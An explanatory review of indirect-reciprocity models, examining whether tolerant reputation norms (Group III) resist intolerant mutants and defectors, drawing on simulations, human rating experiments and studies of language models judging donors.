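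Eight of the new pairs use the same assessment rules as the leading eight and cooperate almost as much. Each differs from the leading-eight strategy with the same rule only in what a bad donor does when she meets a bad recipient. In the new counterparts of IIIa and IIIb, she helps, even though observers will still consider her bad. Normally a mutant who didn't give this useless help would invade. According to Wei and colleagues' formulas, stereotyping in about 3% of decisions is enough to stop this mutant under IIIa's rule, and 1.5% under IIIb's.

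These new partners do not have Group III's full protection. They produce the same reputations as IIIa and IIIb, so if nobody misjudges, a share 1 − ε of people are good and a defector is always bad. But now the bad residents help her. She earns *bε*(1 − ε), while residents earn (*b* − *c*)(1 − ε)(1 − ε + ε²), so she can invade when

*b*/*c* < (1 − ε + ε²)/(1 − ε)².

If *b* is twice *c*, this happens once 38% of attempts to help fail, compared with 50% in Groups I and II. An intolerant mutant from a tiny subpopulation behaves almost like a defector and can invade under nearly the same condition. Group III's resistance therefore depends on its action rule as well as its verdicts.

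### Does scarcity favour one's own group?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, found that poor environments favour norms that maintain good reputations and cooperation within a group. Scarcity works differently in their model, so this result may not support the link between economic stress and intolerance.

In Jiang and colleagues' model, hardship changes how much a donor loses by refusing to help, rather than how often help fails. They describe the environment by a number *n*, from 0 for extreme scarcity to 1 for abundance. A donor loses *nc* by helping and (1 − *n*)*c* by refusing. At *n* = 1 this is the ordinary donation game. When *n* is below one half, the donor loses more by refusing than by helping. Their example is a fishery, where people are tempted to overfish when stocks are plentiful but must show restraint to survive a severe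 shortage.

The change reverses the effect of hardship. If observers make no mistakes, a population that helps only good people resists defectors when

*b*/*c* > (2*n* − 1)/(1 − ε).

At *n* = 1 this gives the threshold found earlier for Groups I and II. If 60% of attempts to help fail, the benefit must be 2.5 times the cost at *n* = 1 but only 1.25 times the cost at *n* = 0.75, and any benefit is enough at *n* = 0.5. Scarcity makes the population harder for defectors to enter. Below *n* = 0.5, Ines would also lose by her hostility, because each refusal to help an outsider would leave her worse off than helping.

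The finding about groups comes from a contest between two norms. Everyone helps only those they consider good, but the population contains two gossip groups, each with its own norm and its own shared opinions. When the groups are equal in size, the first norm spreads if

(*b* − (2*n* − 1)*c*)(*g*₁₁ − *g*₂₂) + (*b* + (2*n* − 1)*c*)(*g*₁₂ − *g*₂₁) > 0,

where *g*₁₁ and *g*₂₂ are the shares of people in good standing within their own group, and *g*₁₂ and *g*₂₁ are the shares in good standing with the other group. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, reputation across groups counts three times as much as reputation at home when resources are abundant (*n* = 1). Under extreme scarcity (*n* = 0), the weights are reversed.

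So scarcity favors norms under which members of a group think well of one another. Members don't benefit from thinking badly of outsiders, and nobody in the model refuses help because of someone's group. This is a reason to expect more mutual aid within groups in hard times, though help to outsiders could increase too.

The same study describes a "paradox of tolerance", in which hardship does not always favor stricter norms. Under the norm called Shunning, anyone who deals with a bad person becomes bad. If the environment is fixed and very poor, image scoring can outcompete Shunning, because Shunning excludes too many potential partners when cooperation is most valuable.

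Image scoring loses this advantage once people's behaviour changes the environment. Jiang and colleagues assume that cooperation restores resources and refusal depletes them. In most of their contests between norms, resources recover whenever more than a third of decisions are cooperative. Stern Judging and Simple Standing then displace image scoring and Shunning. None of these four norms belongs to Group III. Stern Judging is usually the strongest in these contests, but it is one of the strategies that Ines can invade under sufficient stress in the 2014 model.

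Researchers would need to know how much a refusal harms the person who refuses before they could tell which model applies to a given case of hardship. People who share a fishery or an irrigation system may suffer directly when cooperation breaks down, while an employer who rejects a minority applicant in a recession usually doesn't.

### Strict norms that prepare the way for tolerant ones

When intolerance means strictness towards wrongdoers, it can help cooperation to begin even if it later disappears.

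In *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017) simulated 500 people who could each follow any of the 16 second-order norms. Each person privately judged the others and helped those she considered good. After 500 rounds, people adopted new norms that combined the verdicts of two "parents", and people with higher payoffs were more likely to be chosen as parents. Each verdict had a 1% chance of changing at random.

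Cooperation usually developed in stages. At first, most people either considered everyone bad or followed Shunning, and almost no one helped. Once Shunning had driven out those who condemned everyone, Stern Judging spread and cooperation rose sharply. Stern Judging then gave way to Simple Standing and other lenient norms, including one under which everyone counts as good. The same broad shift from strict to tolerant norms occurred with errors of 0.1%, although Stern Judging was less often part of it.

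Yamamoto and colleagues tested which norms this process needed by removing one norm at a time, a method borrowed from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does. Whenever someone was about to adopt the removed norm, the simulation gave them one of the other 15 at random. They called a norm indispensable if cooperation was still below 10% after 1,000 generations without it.

Shunning and image scoring were indispensable without errors, and Simple Standing was too when errors were included. Removing Stern Judging from the error-free simulation limited cooperation to about 30%, even when the benefit of help was large. Yamamoto and colleagues use "unsung heroes" for norms that are essential without having to become the majority norm, such as image scoring. Without image scoring, Shunning could not overcome the people who condemned everyone.

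Shunning and image scoring both condemn every refusal, including a refusal to help a bad person. Under these rules, a defector surrounded by other defectors therefore can't earn a good reputation by refusing to help them. Group III treats bad donors the same way, but like Simple Standing, it excuses good donors who refuse bad recipients. It thus combines in one rule two features that appear at different stages of the simulation. This fits the earlier finding that Staying needs very few discriminators to overcome defectors.

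The agreement is incomplete because the simulation includes neither labels nor third-order norms. The simulation also suggests that people may abandon strict norms once defectors are gone, and they would then lack any protection those norms gave when conditions worsened.

Glaubitz (2024) found a similar trade-off between cooperation and resistance to defectors in a model where observers also update the recipient's reputation. Forgiving rules for recipients raised cooperation but made it easier for defectors to invade, while unforgiving rules did the reverse. Group III likewise resists defectors but gives residents lower payoffs.

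### A threshold for intolerance

A strategy can also be strict in deciding whom to help. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020) defines intolerance as the minimum score *H*₀ that a recipient needs before a discriminator will help. Raising *H*₀ makes discriminators more demanding without changing how they judge individual acts.

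A discriminator remembers the recipient's last five acts and marks each 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. The recipient's score is 0.165 times the mark for the latest act plus 0.835 times the average of all five. Suppose three of a recipient's last five acts were good, including the latest. His score is then 0.165 + 0.835 × 0.6 ≈ 0.67, so he receives help if *H*₀ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7.

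Xia and colleagues placed 2,500 people on a grid where each had eight neighbours. The population began with equal numbers of unconditional helpers, unconditional defectors and discriminators, and people tended to copy neighbours who earned more. The effect of intolerance depended on the assessment rule:

| Assessment rule | Effect of a higher threshold | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning | Less cooperation | Discriminators refuse almost everyone |
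| Image scoring | Less cooperation | Discriminators refuse each other |
| Stern Judging | Less cooperation, which was already rare | At low thresholds defectors receive help; at high ones discriminators refuse almost everyone |
| Simple Standing | More cooperation | Defectors no longer qualify for help |

Under Simple Standing, a defector gets a good mark whenever she refuses to help someone whose last act was also a refusal. In a simplified calculation, about 59% of acts in the starting population are helpful, so about 41% of a defector's refusals earn good marks. If the threshold is below 0.41, discriminators help her and she does better than they do. If it is higher, discriminators refuse to help her but still help each other, because their records are better.

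This agrees with the explanation for Group III, where defectors earn no credit by refusing each other. Under Simple Standing, defectors do earn credit this way, but a demanding threshold makes the credit too small to matter.

The poor result for Stern Judging is harder to generalize. Stern Judging supported cooperation only when the benefit was at least nine times the cost and the threshold was low. Xia and colleagues classify recipients by their last act, so someone who justifiably refused to help a defector counts as a defector herself at her next meeting. In the models discussed earlier, observers would consider her good. This difference weakens Stern Judging in particular because it rates anyone who then helps her as bad.

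### When judging people is costly

The models so far assume that judging others doesn't lower a player's payoff. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) considers people who avoid such a loss by not monitoring others. These people can destabilise cooperation, but it recovers if the community gives them a bad reputation in advance, so that discriminators refuse to help them.

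Group III is exposed to this problem. Suppose keeping track of reputations lowers each resident's payoff by *k* per turn as donor. A mutant who helps everyone avoids this loss. Under IIIa, helping bad people doesn't damage her reputation, so the extra help lowers her payoff by only *cε*(1 − ε). She can invade if *k* is larger than this.

When 1% of attempts to help fail, a cost of 1% of *c* is enough, and this limit rises to 21% when 30% of attempts fail. IIIb is somewhat safer, because a good person who helps a bad one loses her reputation. With *b* twice *c*, its limits at the same two failure rates are about 3% and 44%.

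Costly judgement is therefore most dangerous to Group III in good times, when nearly everyone is good and checking reputations seems pointless. Defectors and intolerant individuals could exploit people who help everyone if such people replaced the residents. The proof that Group III keeps out intolerance assumes that residents keep judging, but they may stop long before hardship arrives.

In other models, a cost helps to preserve a mixed population. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, study people who help everyone after receiving help themselves, and otherwise help only those with a good reputation. If *b* is more than twice *c*, these reciprocators coexist with defectors. In groups of *N* people, and without any cost of complexity, their share settles at

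1 − [*c*/(*b* − *c*)]^(1/(*N* − 1)).

With *b* three times *c*, that is 50% when people meet in pairs and 16% when they meet in groups of five. A small cost of following this more complicated strategy helps keep out other conditional strategies that would destabilize the mixture. In pairs, the mixture survives a cost of up to 12.5% of *c*, but at 5%, reciprocators die out unless they already make up about 6% of the population. Unlike Group III, this strategy preserves some cooperation by coexisting with defectors rather than excluding them.

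### Which results bear on Group III?

The studies of strictness agree with the Group III result about defectors, but most studies of groups address a different question. None of these studies tests someone like Ines against a Group III population. The table compares them by who receives less help and what information people use.

| Study | Who receives less help | Information used | Relation to the Group III result |
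|---|---|---|---|
| Masuda | Outsiders | One reputation for each outside group | Different question: which shared norms sustain favouritism |
| Nakamura and Masuda | Mostly outsiders | Personal reputations shared only within groups | Different question, but the extended equations favour IIIa over IIIb |
| Wei and colleagues | People with a bad reputation, except when mutants stereotype | Personal reputations or the standing of a strategy | Different question: which strategies resist rivals who stereotype |
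| Jiang and colleagues | People with a bad reputation | Reputations shared within gossip groups | Different question: which norms succeed when scarcity makes refusal costly |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | People with a bad reputation | Each person's own opinions | Partial agreement: strict verdicts on refusals remove defectors |
| Xia and colleagues | People with too low a score | The last five acts | Agreement under Simple Standing, where a high threshold excludes defectors |

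## How do people and artificial agents judge the cases that separate the strategies?

In a 2025 experiment that varied the donor's own reputation, people did not restore a bad donor's reputation when she refused to help another bad person, although Group II would. They did give her some credit for helping a bad person, which Group III never does. Their judgments were therefore closest to Group I, which intolerant individuals can invade. Most other experiments, and the largest study of language models, leave out the donor's own reputation, so their results cannot distinguish Group II from Group III.

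### Experiments that leave out the donor's standing

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes how Milinski and colleagues tested in 2001 whether people follow image scoring or standing. Twenty-three groups of six people played 16 rounds of a helping game. Each group also had a seventh player, whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse everyone. Standing excuses people who refuse this player, but image scoring does not. Players refused to help people who had refused the seventh player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The players seemed to expect this, because they made up for refusing the seventh player by refusing others less often.

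Milinski suggests that standing requires too much memory. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on back through earlier interactions. One missing piece of this history can make the judgement impossible, whereas a score added up over many acts is still useful with a few gaps.

Later experiments gave mixed results on how much context matters. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review several of them in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. Ule and colleagues found that, among people who helped conditionally, those who looked only at the recipient's past acts outnumbered those who also considered whom the acts were directed at by about two to one. Swakman and colleagues found that people were more willing to help someone who had refused to help a bad recipient than someone who had refused to help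 a good one. Reviewers also disagree about an experiment by Bolton and colleagues. Milinski counts it as agreeing with the 2001 result, while Tateishi and Imada cite it as evidence that people use context.

People may also follow different moral rules. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) models players who see what a recipient did in her last turn as donor and what her partner had done the turn before. This gives four possible histories and 16 strategies. Only two kinds of cooperative equilibrium are stable, and in both, people with different moral rules coexist. In a laboratory test with two cost-to-benefit ratios, more than 75% of participants used one of the four strategies the theory predicts.

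One strategy in that model helps everyone except a person who refused a helper. It therefore helps a habitual defector who has just refused another defector. This resembles Group II's verdict, but the players cannot see the defector's earlier standing, so they cannot treat her differently from an honest person who made the same refusal.

Gaudeul and colleagues compare this strategy with an agreement among Mediterranean traders in the 11th century. The traders promised never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them, and did not consider it cheating to cheat such an agent. Read literally, their agreement was harsher than the strategy, because a known cheat who cheated another cheat committed no new offence but remained a known cheat.

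### Is a justified refusal good or merely excusable?

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to rate donors in three settings, with 200 Japanese participants in each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, a neighbour asks for personal advice, and the third is an economic giving game. Participants rated the donor on three statements, which gave a total between 3 and 15, with 9 as the midpoint. The median ratings were:

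| What the donor does | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Participants' ratings of refusing to help a bad person centered exactly on the middle of the scale each time. The ratings formed a single peak there, whereas two peaks, one low and one high, would be expected if some participants had followed image scoring and others standing.

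A middling rating could mean that people assign a neutral reputation to anyone who refuses to help a bad person, or that they leave the donor's reputation as it was. The participants knew nothing about the donor's past, so both rules would produce the same rating.

### When the donor's own reputation varies

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, separated the two possibilities. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan, again using the night-shift story, but now the donor as well as the recipient could have a good, bad or unknown reputation. With two possible acts, this made 18 versions, and each participant read one. Participants gave a neutral rating to people they knew nothing about, so the researchers treated an unknown reputation as neutral. A cluster analysis then sorted the ratings of the donor into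 three types:

| Donor's reputation before | After helping anyone | After refusing a bad person | After refusing a neutral or good person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Neutral |
| Neutral | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| Bad | Neutral | Bad | Bad |

The bottom row contains the deciding case. A bad donor who refuses to help a bad person stays bad, which contradicts Group II. A bad donor who helps a bad person rises to neutral, as she would for helping a good person, which contradicts Group III. Yamamoto and colleagues compare the pattern to Ia, the Group I strategy that also lets a good donor help a bad person without losing her reputation. Participants also followed half of Sasaki and colleagues' Staying norm. Refusing to help a bad person left a donor's reputation unchanged, but helping one could change it.

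The evidence on how people judge refusals is stronger than the evidence on how they judge help. Participants read that the donor was unhelpful and then that she helped once, so they may have rated her neutral by averaging the two rather than by applying a rule. They also rated whether she was reliable, likeable and approachable, not whether they would give something up to help her. The experiment also did not show how people in bad standing treat each other, and Group III's protection depends on them refusing to help each other.

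### Would this rule keep intolerance out?

Yamamoto and colleagues also simulated populations that judge by this three-level rule. Each player's action rule specified whether to help bad, neutral and good people. With a benefit three times the cost, 2% of attempts failing and 2% random newcomers, most players came to refuse only bad people, and nearly everyone cooperated. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, most helped only neutral people, and cooperation stayed at about a third.

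Their model has no subpopulations, but labels are easy to add to the cooperative case. Suppose residents refuse only bad people and observers make no mistakes. Solving for the long-run value of each reputation shows that rising from bad to neutral is worth exactly *b*, and rising from neutral to good only ε*b*. Neutral and good people receive the same help, so the higher reputation only protects against the next failure.

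An unconditional defector soon becomes bad and stays that way. As in Group III, nobody helps her, so she earns nothing and cannot invade at any failure rate while *b* exceeds *c*. But this protection is less secure than Group III's. A bad resident who helped another bad person would lose *c* but gain a reputation worth *b*, so she has good reason to help. If residents did this, defectors would receive help, as they do in Group I. The simulations could not show this, because none of their action rules depends on the donor's own reputation.

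Now consider a simple intolerant mutant in A who refuses everyone in B but otherwise acts like the residents. She can invade when

*b*/*c* < [1 − *y*(1 − ε) + *y*²(1 − ε)²] / [1 − *y*(1 − ε)²].

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are:

| Size of A | Intolerant mutant, ε = 0.1 | Tolerant resident, ε = 0.1 | Intolerant mutant, ε = 0.6 | Tolerant resident, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.087 | 0.890 | 0.012 | 0.211 |
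| 50% | 0.631 | 0.890 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| 90% | 0.922 | 0.890 | 0.185 | 0.211 |

Intolerance can enter only large majorities here, and only when help seldom fails. At ε = 0.1, it can enter any subpopulation that makes up more than about 75% of the population. When more than 23% of attempts to help fail, it cannot enter a subpopulation of any size. Both patterns reverse those in the 2014 model, where small groups and hard times favoured intolerance.

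The cushion explains this. A member of a 90% majority refuses an outsider in only one meeting in ten. Refusing usually lowers her from good to neutral, so she loses ε*b*, or 0.2, but saves 1. She then helps someone from her own group and is good again before she meets the next outsider. In hard times she is less often good before she refuses, and she loses more by refusing.

This fits the historical cases of majorities turning on minorities better than the 2014 model does, though it doesn't fit the idea that hardship causes majorities to do so. It also doesn't explain why the refusals fall on one group, since someone who refused a random tenth of people would earn just as much. The mutant is also simpler than Ines, who condemns her own people for helping outsiders as well.

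### Do group labels change people's judgements?

Tateishi and Imada tested labels directly. They divided 604 Japanese participants into a "Klee" group and a "Kandinsky" group according to which paintings they preferred. Each participant rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. The donor and the recipient could each belong to either group.

Participants rated donors about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, and about 4 points higher for helping a good recipient than for helping a bad one. They also rated donors about 4 points higher when the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both were outsiders. When the donor helped, the recipient's reputation changed the rating by about 6 points more for a pair of insiders than for a pair of outsiders, but when the donor refused, the effect of reputation did not depend on group.

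This favouritism is mild and falls far short of intolerance. Unlike Ines, these participants judged outsiders by their behaviour. But the groups had existed for only minutes and had no history of conflict, and Tateishi and Imada warn that real groups may differ.

Ratings may also poorly predict who gets help. The same participants said they would be more willing to donate to someone who had refused to help a good recipient than to someone who had refused to help a bad one, the opposite of what their ratings suggest. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. They did not vary the donor's own reputation, so their experiment did not test the deciding case.

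### Language models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 language models 43,200 short stories in which one person helps or refuses another. Each story included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. With one exception, the models mostly approved of helping good people and condemned refusing them. They disagreed about bad recipients:

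| Model | Approves of helping a bad person | Approves of refusing a bad person | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 68.5% | Simple Standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern Judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between Shunning and image scoring |
| Grok 2 | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave judgments close to those of Group II strategies, but the stories never mention the donor's reputation, so a model that excused refusals only by good donors could have given the same answers. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, often declined to judge, mostly when the donor had refused to help. Pires and colleagues left these cases out of the averages.

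They also varied the names in the stories to suggest different genders and world regions. The largest resulting change in the average verdicts was almost 10%. The models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman, and regional differences grew when the two people seemed to come from different regions. The type of request mattered more. When the story described a concrete need, such as money for food, and spelled out the costs and benefits, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person than when the request was vague. Varying the names can reveal bias, but it doesn't make the model a member of either group, so it doesn't test whether a model would adopt Ines's rules.

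In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) did include the donor's own reputation. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person game in which each player can pay into a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. Each model judged every combination of act and reputations 50 times.

When given only the basic facts of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of not contributing in almost every situation. A bad player with two bad partners could therefore gain approval by contributing but not by refusing, as in Group I. But the models also condemned good players for refusing to contribute with two bad partners, which all of the leading eight excuse, so the models' overall rule was close to image scoring.

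Wei and colleagues then added background to the prompt, either describing what the leading eight have in common or stating the goal of sustaining cooperation while deterring free riders. Both additions made the models more likely to approve of a player who refused two bad partners, whether that player was good or bad. For bad players, this moves the models' judgments closer to Group II.

Models' verdicts on refusals depend partly on how the prompt words the goal. When Pires and colleagues told models simply to maximize cooperation, the verdicts moved the other way, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to cooperate with a bad person fell from 70% to 44%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge differently.

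Wei and colleagues' theory gives a reason for caution about instructing a model to follow Group III, though doing so might seem safer. They found 128 norms that reliably support cooperation in the three-person game, but under twelve of them a population can also become trapped in a state where almost everyone is bad. Under all twelve, as under Group III, a bad player among bad partners stays bad whatever she does. In pairs, a few good people are enough to rescue a Group III population from this state. In groups of three, a bad player may need two good partners at once to recover, and when good people are scarce she almost never finds them. The trap appears only if observers wrongly condemn people far more often than they wrongly approve of them (5% versus 0.01% in the example).

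### Agents that learn from experience

Artificial agents can also learn whom to help by trial and error. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly play the donation game and come to prefer the acts that have brought them the most reward. The discount factor, γ, is how much they value future rewards. At 0 they consider only the current round, and near 1 they value the next round almost as much as the current one. The assessment rule is fixed, and the agents learn only the action rule.

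Geng and colleagues found that when agents can almost always observe reputations, all eight strategies can be sustained under their own assessment rules if

γ > *c*/*b*.

If *b* is twice *c*, an agent must value the next round more than half as much as the current one. In simulations, agents that began by refusing everyone could learn each of the eight strategies.

The condition is the same for all three groups, so it gives no reason to prefer Group III. Geng and colleagues also address a different question from the one studied with the 2014 model. They check whether each prescribed act gives a higher payoff than the alternative to an agent whose partners follow the rule, without introducing intolerant agents or frequent failures of help.

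### What a decisive test would need

The 2025 experiment tested the deciding case only as a rating of a fictional colleague, and without group labels. A stronger test would be a giving game for real money in which everyone can see each player's record. The experimenters would pair donors who have bad records with recipients who do too, then let other players decide whether to help those donors. Under Group I, donors who helped would receive more help afterwards. Under Group II, donors who refused would receive more, and under Group III neither act would make a difference.

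The experimenters could infer the action rule from the donors' choices, but not from ratings. To create economic stress, they could cancel some help at random without telling the observers. They could then give players visible labels and add a few confederates who refuse everyone from the other group, much as Milinski's team did with their seventh player. If the confederates earned less than the tolerant players at every failure rate, the group would have the resistance that the theory predicts for IIIa and IIIb.

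For language models, the change is smaller. Pires and colleagues' stories would need one more sentence, giving the donor's reputation before she acts.
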